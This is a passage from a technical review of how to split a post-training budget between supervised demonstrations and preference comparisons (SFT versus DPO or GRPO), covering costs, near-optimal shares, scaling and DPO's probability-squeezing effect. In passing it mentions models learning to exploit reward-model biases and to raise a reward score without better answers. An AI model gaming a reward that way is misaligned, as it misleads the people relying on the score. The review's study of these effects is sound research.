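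With so few pairs, their quality can matter more than their number. *BITS Pilani at SemEval-2026 Task 9* (2026) describes a model for detecting polarising text. After SFT, its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.780. DPO on 330 pairs raised the score to 0.789, but DPO on 721 pairs lowered it to 0.764. The larger set cut missed cases from 158 to 64 but doubled false alarms from 137 to 274. A filter produced the 330 pairs by removing duplicates and pairs with mismatched lengths from the 721, so the lower score may be due to the quality of the extra pairs.

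### Why mathematics gained little

Even the best division improved only modestly on SFT alone in maths. The match between 5,000 and 20,000 examples in maths may therefore mostly reflect performance that had levelled off regardless of how the budget was divided.

One likely cause is the advantage of the maths demonstrations, and another is the grading. GPT-4o gave each answer a single score from 1 to 5 for correctness and format together. A wrong solution in perfect format received 3, a correct one with a slip in the format received 4, and only a correct solution in perfect format received 5. Some pairs could therefore differ only in format, which a student would already have learned from the demonstrations. Each such pair uses part of the budget, but the student learns very little mathematics from it.

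The small gain in the sweep probably has more to do with these particular pairs than with a third possible cause, a general limit on how much DPO can add in maths. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, DPO raised the GSM8K score of a model that had already been through full SFT by more than five points, even though the chosen answers came from a model no better at GSM8K.

### When demonstrations and comparisons cost different amounts

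Raghavendra and colleagues then asked how unequal prices would change the advice. They redrew their existing curves for maths and instruction following on Llama 3.1 8B with money on the horizontal axis, varying the ratio of the price of a demonstration to the price of a comparison from 10:1 to 1:5. They trained no new models, so the scores stayed the same and only the costs changed.

The mix of 1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 comparisons shows the effect most clearly. The table lists how many demonstrations the same money would buy if the developer spent it all on SFT.

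| Price of a demonstration to price of a comparison | Demonstrations for the same money | Part of the mix's cost that goes to demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 10:1 | 1,625 | 77% |
| 2:1 (roughly what GPT-4o cost) | 3,125 | 40% |
| 1:1 | 5,000 | 25% |
| 1:5 | 20,000 | 6% |

If a demonstration costs ten times as much as a comparison, giving up the 3,750 comparisons would pay for only 375 more demonstrations, so the mix is good value. If a demonstration costs a fifth as much as a comparison, it would pay for 18,750 more, and SFT alone becomes a strong alternative. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that at most prices it is better to spend more on comparisons after some initial SFT. They favor spending more on demonstrations when the budget is small or when a demonstration costs much less than a comparison.

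Demonstrations can be free, as the Reddit summaries were for OpenAI. A company with years of good answers from its support staff might also have demonstrations it doesn't need to pay for.

The sweep stops at 20,000 examples, which limits what the redrawn curves can show when demonstrations are relatively cheap. At a cost ratio of 1:5, 20,000 demonstrations cost as much as a 25% mix of only 5,000 examples, so the curves can't show whether a larger mix would beat a set of demonstrations that costs the same.

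The table also exposes an ambiguity in the advice to spend mostly on comparisons. Three comparisons for every demonstration is a ratio of examples. At 10:1, a developer who follows it spends 77% of the money on demonstrations. If the supervised share is instead a fraction of the money, as it is in Wang and colleagues' work on prices, then a budget of *B* dollars and a share *s* buy

$$n_{demo} = \frac{sB}{c_{demo}}, \qquad n_{pair} = \frac{(1-s)B}{c_{pair}}$$

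where *c* is the price of one example of each kind. Suppose the budget is $20, a demonstration costs $0.002, a comparison costs $0.001 and the share is 25%. The developer spends $5 on 2,500 demonstrations and $15 on 15,000 pairs. If the price of a demonstration rises to $0.01, ten times the price of a pair, the same share buys 500 demonstrations and still 15,000 pairs. By count, demonstrations have gone from 14% of the data to 3%.

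Keeping the share of the budget spent on demonstrations fixed may be a mistake here. If the task needs about 1,000 demonstrations before comparisons become useful, the developer should raise that share to 50%, which buys 1,000 demonstrations and 10,000 pairs. A high price per demonstration is a reason to buy fewer, but demonstrations can still take a larger share of the budget. The original 2,500 would cost $25, more than the whole budget.

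The higher price of demonstrations hurts more when SFT is used alone. A $20 budget buys 10,000 demonstrations at $0.002 each but only 2,000 at $0.01, and there are no comparisons to make up for the loss.

These calculations leave out the cost of computing. Raghavendra and colleagues argue that it is too small to matter, at about $0.00001 per example, but their own figures of one hour to train on 10,000 examples at $1.75 an hour give $0.000175. Wang and colleagues measured up to $0.0003 per example for DPO on an 8B model, and found that DPO takes two to three times as long as SFT. A cost of $0.0003 is negligible next to a dollar for a human annotator, but it is more than a quarter of the $0.0011 price of a GPT-4o label. Including it would lower the price ratio for the maths data from about 2.1 to about 1.7, which slightly weakens the case for comparisons.

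### Limits of the design

The sweep used only fixed sets of pairs. This keeps the comparison clean, since every run draws on the same data without needing a reward model, but it may underestimate how much the second stage can help. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) compares DPO on fixed pairs with online DPO, which builds new pairs from the model's own answers during training. The experiments started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already been post-trained. On Math500, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 47.4% to 53.7% with fixed pairs and to 58.7% with online DPO. On AlpacaEval, where a GPT-4 model judges answers to general requests, the win rate rose from 27.3% to 53.2% with fixed pairs and to 83.1% with online DPO.

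*CroCo* (2026), which studies preference tuning across languages, reports the opposite. DPO on fixed pairs gained about 0.6 over the baseline and kept the gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the baseline. The paper's explanation is that an external reward model has biases, which a model learns to exploit as it keeps training against the scores. This explanation must be incomplete, because the AlpacaEval result also relied on an external reward model. Online training probably helps when the scores are reliable enough, which is easiest to achieve in maths, where a program can check the final answer.

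Online training would also change how the budget is spent. The developer would pay for a way to score answers and could then generate as many pairs as the computing budget allows, so the price per pair would no longer be a useful measure. A maths checker needs only the correct final answers, but a reward model for open-ended requests needs its own comparisons, and the sweep doesn't show how many.

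Training on one task at a time is a larger simplification. Raghavendra and colleagues left out general chat datasets to measure each skill separately, but a developer of a general assistant has to improve many skills in one model, and preference tuning for one can damage another. In the online experiments, training only on ordinary chat requests lowered Llama's Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%, while training on chat and maths together raised it to 57.3%. A large budget of comparisons for a single skill might therefore look better in the sweep than in a finished product.

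GPT-4o annotated the maths data, where the test checks the answer, and judged summarisation and helpfulness, where people supplied the preference labels. Keeping these tasks separate avoids the worst form of a known bias, in which language models favour models trained on data from themselves or a related model. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports an average bias score of 23.6% when the same model generated the data and judged the answers, and 2.8% when the generator and judge came from different series of the same family. GPT-4o's judgements may still differ from people's, for example by favouring longer answers. If models learn to produce the answers it favours faster from comparisons than from demonstrations, the win rates would favour a low supervised share.

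LoRA could have a similar effect. Feng and Yang found that DPO after SFT raised accuracy at recognising paraphrases by 0.8 points with LoRA but only 0.2 with full fine-tuning. SFT with LoRA had reached a lower accuracy, which left DPO more room to improve it. They ran each setting only once, on a very small model, so this is weak evidence, but it is a reason to recheck the best division found with LoRA before using it with full fine-tuning.

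The sweep is also too coarse to identify an exact optimum. Its lowest share above zero is 25%, so if 25% scores best, the true optimum could be 15% or 35%. With 500 test prompts, a win rate near 50% also has a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points. Using the same prompts for every model makes comparisons somewhat more precise, but if one share leads its neighbour by only a point or two, that is still weak evidence that it is better.

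## How exact must the division be, and does it hold for larger models?

A rough guess at the best share is good enough if the score falls only slightly on either side of it, but a developer needs a finer search if the score falls steeply. Wang and colleagues measured how quickly the score falls, and tested whether a share that works for a small model also works for a large one.

### The near-optimal region

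Write *r* for the supervised share, *N* for the size of the model, *B* for the budget and *P*(*N*, *r*, *B*) for the resulting score. The near-optimal region for a tolerance ε is

$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon(N,B) = \left\{\, r \in [0,1] \;:\; P(N,r,B) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\max_{r'} P(N,r',B) \,\right\}$$

At a tolerance of 5%, this is every share that scores at least 95% as well as the best one. The following accuracies are invented, for a small and a large model trained with the same budget:

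| Supervised share | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22 | 58 |
| 25% | 39 | 80 |
| 50% | 40 | 79 |
| 75% | 37 | 77 |
| 100% | 33 | 73 |

The large model's best score is 80, so a 5% tolerance includes scores of 76 or more, and the region runs from 25% to 75%. A 10% tolerance lowers the threshold to 72, which also includes SFT alone. The region's width, the distance between its lowest and highest shares, therefore grows from 50% to 75% of the possible range. For the small model, the region runs from 25% to 50% at the 5% tolerance and from 25% to 75% at the 10% tolerance.

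Wang and colleagues used the same four tasks and mostly the same data as Raghavendra and colleagues. They trained Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion on all four tasks. For maths and instruction following, they added a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and three Qwen 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Budgets went up to 15,000 examples, and the main analysis averages over budgets of 5,000 or more.

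Two of the measures also changed. A reward model scored helpfulness, and ROUGE-L scored summaries by counting the words they share, in the same order, with a reference text. ROUGE-L may understate the value of comparisons because it rewards matching a reference, which is close to what SFT trains a model to do.

At a tolerance of 10%, the region covered 55% to 75% of the possible range on most tasks for Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The curves for different shares moved closer together as the budget grew past 5,000, so the exact division mattered less.

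Every one of these tests used the same kind of task as the training data. Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, provide a check on less familiar inputs. They divided 20,000 examples between SFT and reinforcement learning with GRPO to train a model that predicts what proteins do, then tested it on species from the training data and on two species it had not seen. The scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 1:

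| Supervised share | Familiar species | New species |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.771 | 0.795 |
| 20% | 0.947 | 0.969 |
| 25% | 0.943 | 0.962 |
| 40% | 0.917 | 0.936 |
| 50% | 0.929 | 0.957 |
| 60% | 0.906 | 0.910 |
| 80% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| 100% | 0.277 | 0.318 |

By the formula above, the 5% region runs from 20% to 60% for familiar species and from 20% to 50% for new ones. The 10% region runs from 20% to 80% for both, a width of 60 percentage points, which fits the range Wang and colleagues found. The two extremes are far outside that region. The table doesn't show how far below 20% the share could go before the score dropped.

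### From small models to large ones

Wang and colleagues found that the region usually widened as models grew. For Qwen 2.5 on summarisation, however, it narrowed slightly at high tolerances, where the small models' regions were already wide, and on maths it narrowed slightly at 14 billion parameters.

They measured transfer as the fraction of a small model's near-optimal shares that are also near-optimal for a larger model with the same budget:

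$$T_\varepsilon(N_s \to N_t; B) = \frac{|\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon(N_s,B) \cap \mathcal{R}_\varepsilon(N_t,B)|}{|\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon(N_s,B)|}$$

In the invented example, the best share is 50% for the small model and 25% for the large one, so the single best share doesn't transfer and *T* is 0. At a tolerance of 5%, the small model's region contains 25% and 50%. Both are in the large model's region, so *T* is 1.

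The real results followed this pattern. The single best share sometimes transferred well, but not consistently, especially within the Qwen 2.5 family. A modest tolerance made transfer higher and more consistent. Some of this improvement is automatic, because almost any recommended share will fall inside a large model's region if that region is wide. If the region contains four of the five shares, a share picked at random will fall inside it 80% of the time.

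### How much depends on the tolerance

Part of the widening can also come from the larger model's higher score. In the invented example, both models lose three points at a share of 75% and seven at 100%, so the large model is no less sensitive to the division. Its region is wider only because 5% of its score of 80 is four points, while 5% of the small model's 40 is two.

Wang and colleagues tested for this by repeating part of the analysis with an absolute tolerance. They set the tolerance to a percentage of the smallest model's best score and let every model in the family fall short of its own best by that many points. In the invented example, a 5% tolerance is then two points for both models, so both regions run from 25% to 50% and the widening disappears.

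In the real data, the region of acceptable shares still mostly widened as Qwen models grew. The trend was weaker for Llama on instruction following, where the region first widened and then narrowed. On maths, the region shrank as Llama models grew, and the 8B model had only one acceptable share at every tolerance tested.

Wang and colleagues point out that the 1B Llama model is so poor at maths that a margin based on its score is very small for the 8B model, but a developer may still care about the lost points. If the 1B model's best accuracy were 30%, a 10% margin would be three points. If only one share were acceptable under that margin, every other share on the grid would lower the 8B model's accuracy by more than three points. The researchers seem right to treat the widening as a result of holding a relative tolerance fixed, not as evidence that larger models are less sensitive to the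 division.

With the absolute tolerance, near-optimal shares still transferred far better than the single best share in three of the four settings, even though the range of near-optimal shares was generally narrower in the larger models. A wide range in the larger models therefore can't fully explain the better transfer. In the fourth setting, Llama on maths, the same share was best across sizes, so allowing a tolerance couldn't improve transfer.

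A relative tolerance can also hide losses that matter. If the best accuracy is 80%, a model with 76% accuracy is within 5% of the best but gives a fifth more wrong answers. A 10% tolerance would allow two fifths more.

The helpfulness results are even harder to interpret. Qwen 2.5 7B scored about 2.0 before post-training and about 2.3 after it with the larger budgets. With a 10% tolerance, any score above 2.07 counts as near-optimal, so a division could miss about three quarters of the gain and still qualify. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the wide near-optimal region for helpfulness may partly reflect saturation, meaning that no division improved the model much.

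Taking percentages of a reward model's scores is also a problem because their zero point is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every score would leave all the preferences unchanged, but it would turn 2.0 and 2.3 into 12.0 and 12.3, which are within 3% of each other. The widths for helpfulness therefore depend partly on how the reward model is calibrated.

### Finding a share with a small model

Wang and colleagues turn the transfer result into a procedure with three steps:

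1. Train the smallest model in the family at each of the five shares, using the same budget as the final run.
2. Choose a tolerance. They recommend 5% to 10%.
3. Find the small model's near-optimal region and use its midpoint for the large model, or the nearest share on the grid if the final run has to use one of those.

For the invented small model, a tolerance of 5% gives a region from 25% to 50%, so the large model would use 37.5%.

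The procedure was tested on existing runs of Llama and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 8 billion parameters. The share it picked fell inside the larger model's region in 94.3% of cases at a tolerance of 5% and in 97.1% at 10%. The cases have models and data in common, so there were fewer independent tests than cases.

For three combinations of model family and task, they also compared recommendations from the small model with always dividing the budget in half. The figures are the percentage of cases in which each landed in the larger model's region:

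| Model family and task | Tolerance | Small-model sweep | Always half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, helpfulness | 5% | 95% | 20% |
| Llama, instruction following | 5% | 95% | 40% |
| Qwen 2.5, instruction following | 5% | 90% | 60% |
| Llama, helpfulness | 10% | 100% | 70% |
| Llama, instruction following | 10% | 95% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5, instruction following | 10% | 100% | 100% |

A 50% share is often good enough at the looser tolerance but usually not at 5%, so the region can be wide without being centred on 50%. The table would be more useful if it included a fixed share of 25%, the split that Raghavendra and colleagues suggest. Without it, the results show that the sweep beats one simple rule, but not the best-known one.

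With 10,000 examples, testing all five shares on the 1B model takes about 100 minutes of GPU time and costs about $2.10, the same as one run on the 8B model. Testing all five on the 8B model would take about 500 minutes.

The data are the larger expense. With a budget of 10,000 examples, a developer needs 10,000 demonstrations to test SFT alone and 10,000 comparisons to test preference tuning alone, so the full sweep takes twice the budget. Leaving out these two extremes only reduces the total to 15,000, or 7,500 of each, and a developer who had bought that much data would probably want to train on all of it.

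Wang and colleagues say that their budget excludes the cost of searching for the best division. The procedure is most useful when a developer already has suitable data, for example from a similar task, and wants to know what to buy for a new one. A small pilot would cost less, but the division it finds may not suit the full budget. Wang and colleagues tested transfer only between models with the same budget, and the best share of supervised data tends to fall as the budget grows.

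### When a small model can mislead

A developer who chooses a method by testing a small model can end up with the wrong one for a larger model. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes on grade-school maths. At 1.5 billion parameters, SFT reached 54.4% and DPO 49.1%. At 7 billion, DPO reached 83.9% and SFT only 76.4%, barely above the 75.8% the model had scored before either.

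This result applies more to the extremes than to mixtures, because Li compared SFT alone with DPO alone. Li also started from models that had already been post-trained, so the larger one had little left to learn from demonstrations. Choosing the midpoint of a region gives some protection against such reversals because it usually keeps some of both kinds of data.

The midpoint of the 5% region is a safe choice only if the region has no gap. Wang and colleagues found few gaps, but there is one in another experiment by Fesser and colleagues. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to choose drug targets, dividing eight passes over about 1,500 examples between SFT and GRPO. On familiar diseases, accuracy was 82% to 85% with one to three passes of SFT, 64% to 74% with four to seven, and 86% with eight. The 5% region therefore contains one, two, three and eight passes. Its midpoint is 4.5 passes, between settings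 that scored 74% and 64%. The test was small (the scores are consistent with 72 questions), but a drop of 22 points is unlikely to be chance alone. Checking the scores for all the tested divisions before taking the midpoint would prevent this mistake.

Training settings can also change how datasets rank. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied how developers use small models to choose pretraining data. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of a dataset and found that slightly raising the learning rate reversed which version looked better. To fix this, they trained the small model with a very low learning rate. Across 23 datasets, its rankings then closely matched those of a tuned model with a billion parameters (rank correlation above 0.95).

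It is unclear whether that remedy would work in post-training, where DPO already uses low learning rates. When the team studying budgets doubled the learning rate or trained for fewer passes with Llama on instruction following, the region still widened with model size and transferred better than the single best share. This shows that the overall pattern is robust, but a share chosen at one learning rate might still be poor at another.

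Most of the budget results come from one run per setting, so chance could affect them too. Three-run checks on Llama for maths and summarisation gave similar curves and regions, but other experiments have been less stable. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model three times with LoRA to reason in Greek, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial values of the added weights and the order of the data. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. They estimate that reliably detecting a 6.3-point difference would take about 11 runs per setting. Their models and test were very different from those in the budget experiments, so the amount of variation may differ too.

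In a sweep of five shares, an unlucky run can push a good share out of the region, and a lucky one can raise the score that the other shares must reach to be included. This is a good reason to aim for a region instead of a single best share, and to repeat any run that seems out of line with its neighbours.

Choosing a suitable benchmark can reduce the problem. *Signal and Noise* (2025) used models with 60 to 750 million parameters to predict which of 25 pretraining datasets would be better for a one-billion-parameter model. The predictions were right more often on benchmarks where the differences between models' scores were large relative to the fluctuations late in training (a correlation of 0.79). A developer could check this ratio on the small model before relying on its sweep.

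### Rewards, prices and GPU time

Replacing DPO with GRPO gave similar results. Wang and colleagues tested GRPO on Llama models for all four tasks, counting each prompt with a reward as one example. The region again widened as the tolerance increased and transferred better than the single best share, although the results fluctuated more, especially on helpfulness. For most tasks, the reward was also the final test measure. This makes the comparison between shares consistent, but it could hide cases where the model learned to raise the score without writing better answers.

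They then varied the price of a demonstration, with DPO as the second stage. A comparison cost $0.001, and a demonstration cost one, two, five or ten times as much. On maths and summarisation, the region generally widened as demonstrations became more expensive.

The region may be wide when demonstrations are expensive because changing the share then changes the number of demonstrations less. With a budget of $10 and equal prices, raising the share from 25% to 50% adds 2,500 demonstrations. If demonstrations cost ten times as much, it adds only 250. Expensive demonstrations may still worsen results, because the region is defined relative to the best result available at the same prices, and that result may itself be worse.

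The picture changes when GPU time is the limit. Because DPO is slower than SFT, a demonstration costs about half as much as a comparison. For Llama on maths, the widths were then:

| Model size | 2% tolerance | 5% tolerance | 10% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3B | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| 8B | 0% | 13% | 25% |

A width of 0% means that only one share on the grid was acceptable. That share was the same for all three model sizes, so it transferred perfectly between them. This result covers one task and one model family, but it shows that two-stage training does not always have a wide range of acceptable shares. A developer with plenty of data and few GPUs may have to choose the share much more carefully than one who pays for annotation.

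Theory also suggests that different rules apply to dividing a computing budget. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) analyses a much simpler system, a classifier that makes six yes-or-no decisions in a row. SFT corrects every decision but sometimes gives the wrong label, while reinforcement learning gives a reward only when all six decisions are right. If each decision is right half the time, the classifier earns a reward in 1.6% of attempts. If each is right 90% of the time, it earns one in 53%. A period of SFT can therefore make rewards frequent enough to learn from.

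When Patel and colleagues optimised how computing was divided among pretraining, SFT and reinforcement learning, the best share for reinforcement learning first rose and then fell as the total budget grew. Noisier SFT labels raised that share. With pretraining held fixed, a larger fine-tuning budget favoured more SFT, the reverse of the trend that Raghavendra and colleagues found for annotation budgets. The two results are compatible because Patel and colleagues' theory treats data as free and uses automatic rewards instead of comparisons, but advice about an annotation budget may not hold for a computing budget.

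### Choosing within the region

Based on these results, three comparisons per demonstration seems to be one of several reasonable choices for annotation budgets of 5,000 examples or more. The best split varies by task and model, and many other splits perform within 5% or 10% of it.

Price is then a stronger reason than performance to favour comparisons. Suppose that, for 10,000 examples, demonstration shares of 25% and 50% are both in the region, and a demonstration costs twice as much as a comparison. The 25% share costs as much as 12,500 comparisons and the 50% share as much as 15,000, so the lower share saves 17%. If the prices are equal, the saving disappears, and a developer who already has plenty of good demonstrations might as well use more of them.

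Performance on unfamiliar inputs is another reason to prefer the lower end. Fesser and colleagues divided eight training passes between SFT and GRPO for two models and two tasks. On unfamiliar test data, one to three passes of SFT came within 5% of the best result in all four cases, while zero passes and five or more never did. This is only indirect support for a low supervised share, because they divided training time rather than money for demonstrations and comparisons.

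The region is less dependable at smaller budgets. When Wang and colleagues included budgets as small as 1,000 examples, the widening and the transfer both weakened, most clearly on instruction following. For budgets of about 1,000 examples, they recommend sweeping the shares on the final model itself, since each run takes little compute.

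## What goes wrong without the supervised stage?

Many proportions of supervised data give similar results, but using none usually gives worse ones. When Raghavendra and colleagues ran DPO directly on small base models, performance improved little or not at all on any of their four tasks. With enough comparisons, larger models got better at summarising and following instructions, but they improved only modestly in maths. Zephyr's developers also got poor results without SFT in 2023, and *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (Feng and Pilanci, 2026) still describes the SFT stage as "typically imperative to convergence".

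This cold-start problem has two likely causes. A preference pair provides no training signal about anything its two answers have in common, and lowering the probability of an unlikely answer can make other unlikely answers even less likely.

### What the pairs leave out

Suppose a developer wants worked solutions that begin with "Step 1:", and both answers in a pair begin that way. Write *s* for the shared opening and *a* and *b* for what follows it in the chosen and rejected answers. A model writes one token at a time, so

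$$\log \pi(y_w \mid x) = \log \pi(s \mid x) + \log \pi(a \mid x, s), \qquad \log \pi(y_l \mid x) = \log \pi(s \mid x) + \log \pi(b \mid x, s)$$

DPO uses only the difference between the two answers, so if both open with "Step 1:", the terms for that opening cancel for both the model and the reference model. The DPO loss is the same whether the model opens with "Step 1:" once in a thousand attempts or every time. But the SFT loss on the chosen answer falls by 6.2 if the probability of that opening rises from 0.001 to 0.5.

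The two answers in each maths pair in the budget sweep probably had similar formats, because the same fine-tuned Llama model wrote both. The base model often answered this kind of problem with only a number or phrase. The pairs showed which of two worked solutions was better, but did little to directly train the base model to write worked solutions in the first place.

The model can still pick up some of the format indirectly. The same weights produce every token, so training on the later steps of a solution also affects how the model begins one.

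### Where the probability goes

DPO lowers its loss by widening the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, which it can do by making the rejected answer less likely. A language model gives each option a score, then exponentiates the scores and rescales them to sum to one to get probabilities. A training step that only pushes one option down also raises every other option's score in proportion to its current probability, so the options the model already favours gain the most.

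Suppose a model has just four possible answers to a maths problem. The table shows the effect of one step that pushes down the rejected answer, first in an invented base model and then in the same model after SFT:

| Answer | Base model, before | Base model, after | SFT model, before | SFT model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bare guess | 90% | 95.7% | 10% | 10% |
| Chosen solution | 6% | 2.8% | 40% | 54% |
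| Another worked solution | 3% | 1.3% | 20% | 22% |
| Rejected solution | 1% | 0.2% | 30% | 14% |

In the base model, the guess's score rises by 0.90 and the chosen solution's by only 0.06. After rescaling, the chosen solution is less than half as likely as before, but it is now 17 times as likely as the rejected one, up from 6 times. The DPO loss has therefore fallen even though the model is less likely to write a good answer. In the SFT model, the same step makes the chosen solution more likely, because it was already the most likely answer.

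In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) call this the squeezing effect. They prove that it occurs in logistic regression and show that it tends to be stronger when the rejected answer is less likely to begin with.

DPO also pushes up the probability of the chosen answer. If a network could adjust the four scores separately, the upward and downward pushes together would raise the base model's probability for the chosen solution from 6% to about 15%. Real answers are harder to adjust separately because they depend on the same weights, so an update meant for one also moves the other. And once two long answers diverge, the model predicts their tokens from different preceding text, so the pushes no longer balance at each position.

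Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trained models on one prompt at a time and showed that the effect can be large even with single-token answers. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03 during training, while harmless variants such as lowercase "yes" became more likely. But when they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became more likely.

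Their analysis attributes this to similarity between the model's internal representations of the two answers. The more alike these are, the more probability the chosen answer tends to lose. For example, training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" mostly pushes it away from "Never", and much of that push also moves it away from "No".

These models had gone through a round of SFT on the preferred tokens, so SFT doesn't prevent the problem. Razin and colleagues found similar drops in base models without SFT. In a more realistic test, they tried to make Llama 3 8B Instruct refuse unsafe requests more often through preference tuning. Its refusal rate instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the preference pairs whose two answers were most similar largely prevented this.

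Ren and Sutherland observed squeezing with full-length answers. They trained Pythia and Qwen 1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples, first with SFT and then with DPO. During DPO, the chosen answers, the rejected answers and rephrasings of both all became less likely, and the probability moved to whichever next token was already most likely. The log-probability of those tokens, summed over an answer, rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes over the data. During SFT, the log-probability of the chosen answers had risen only from −130 to −90. When a model's probability becomes this concentrated on the tokens it already favored, it can start repeating phrases.

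They also tested a remedy: running SFT on the rejected answers as well as the chosen ones. This makes the rejected answers more likely, so DPO no longer has to lower the probability of answers that are already unlikely. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than one with ordinary SFT, winning 47% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT. After four passes of DPO, it won 69%, or 60% with Claude as the judge. Better demonstrations can't explain the gain, since the remedy added only the worse answers to the SFT data. The result supports the idea that DPO works better when both answers in a pair are reasonably likely at the start.

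Later work has found the same fall in probability. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that, after DPO, both chosen and rejected answers became much less likely on test data as well as training data. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) warns that a growing gap between the two probabilities can hide this fall. Its method weakens the downward push on the rejected answer only when that answer is already very unlikely.

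DPO's downward push can do harm, but it may also be part of the reason that DPO often generalises better than SFT. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated DPO's upward and downward pushes and found that, late in training, the downward push affected behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

Squeezing is a plausible cause of the cold-start problem, but the evidence is indirect. Ren and Sutherland ran DPO after SFT, and Raghavendra and colleagues measured accuracy, format and length, not probabilities. A direct test would track the probability of worked solutions while training a base model on maths with DPO.

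### With 1,000, 100 or no demonstrations

Raghavendra and colleagues tested how much SFT is enough to avoid the problem by training Llama 3.1 8B on a fixed total of 10,000 examples. They used 1,000, 100 or no demonstrations, and the remaining examples were preference data. They ran the experiment on maths and instruction following, with both DPO and KTO.

In maths, even a small share of supervised data made a large difference with either method. Raghavendra and colleagues reported a 15% to 20% improvement on GSM8K when a tenth of the budget or less went to demonstrations. In instruction following, accuracy improved more gradually as the number of demonstrations grew.

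The difference between instruction following and maths fits the explanation above. A base model has seen plenty of letters, lists and short essays, so it can attempt most instructions without learning a new way to answer. If one answer obeys a word limit and the other doesn't, the pair shows the relevant difference. In maths, the model first has to start writing out its reasoning. Both worked solutions in a pair already do this, so the difference between them doesn't show it.

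The researchers also checked 50 responses to GSM8K test problems by hand. For each one, they recorded whether the final answer was right, whether the response contained multi-step reasoning, and whether it followed the exact format in the instructions. They did not check whether the reasoning steps were correct.

The base model often gave no steps, despite instructions to include them. After DPO on 10,000 comparisons, it reasoned in steps more often, but it didn't learn the exact format and its accuracy hardly improved. After training on 1,000 demonstrations and then 9,000 comparisons, it followed the format and got many more answers right. A sample of fifty answers has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points, so it can show only large differences like these.

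One of the test problems asks for the price of a pair of boots that costs $5 more than two pairs of heels. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other twice as much, so the boots cost $104. Raghavendra and colleagues print four answers:

| Training | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | States that the boots cost $200, with no working |
| 1,000 demonstrations | Perfect format, but subtracts the $5 and gets $94 |
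| 10,000 comparisons | Numbered lines that repeat the sum "38 + 0" and never reach an answer |
| 1,000 demonstrations, then 9,000 comparisons | Perfect format and the right answer |

The third model numbered its lines "1:", "2:" and so on, without the word "Step" that the format required. This error would be likely if the model had learned the format only indirectly, but a single answer is weak evidence.

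The lengths of the 50 answers show a similar pattern. The base model's answers averaged 289 characters, so many must have been longer than a bare number. After training on 10,000 comparisons and no demonstrations, the average was 568, well above the training answers' average of 457, and much of the extra text was rambling. When the model was trained on 1,000 demonstrations before the comparisons, the average was 446.

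The gain of 15% to 20% doesn't show how much SFT helps DPO, because the demonstrations also teach maths directly, as they did in Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx's runs with SFT alone. The demonstrations in the cold-start experiment also used GSM8K's training problems, while the comparisons used grade-school problems from Tülu 3, so only the runs with SFT included training problems from the same source as the test. These distinctions matter less to a developer dividing a budget, since the demonstrations are worth buying whichever way they help.

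The source of the pairs may also have made the cold start worse. Answers from a fine-tuned model are unlikely under the base model, and squeezing is strongest when answers are unlikely. The base model's own answers would have been more likely, but if most of them are bare guesses, most pairs would compare one guess with another.

### The pull of the reference model

When DPO starts from a base model, that model normally serves as the reference too, so the penalty for moving away from it keeps the trained model close to the behaviour that training is meant to change. Lowering beta lets the model move further from the reference, but it improved maths only slightly when Raghavendra and colleagues tried it with 1,000 and 10,000 comparisons. Any opening text that two answers share still cancels out of the loss, whatever the value of beta.

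Lowering beta also has a limit. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, ran DPO on two SFT models at a range of settings. The scores are win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, adjusted for length:

| Beta | Mistral 7B | Tülu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.6 | 8.5 |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 9.4 |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 10.5 |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 7.9 |
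| 0.005 | 12.4 | Degenerate output |

Both models did best with beta well below the usual 0.1, but at slightly lower values one lost a quarter of its score and the other stopped producing usable text. Liu and colleagues found that a low beta lets DPO change the probabilities of a few tokens enormously. Among common tokens, the end-of-answer marker lost the most probability, so the models wrote more. This may also help explain why DPO makes base models ramble, since a model normally learns during SFT to stop after answering.

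Even an SFT model's probabilities poorly predict which answers people prefer. Before DPO, Liu and colleagues' Mistral model assigned the better answer a higher probability in only 43.5% of pairs. DPO raised this to 49.5% with a beta of 0.1 and 60.5% with a beta of 0.01.

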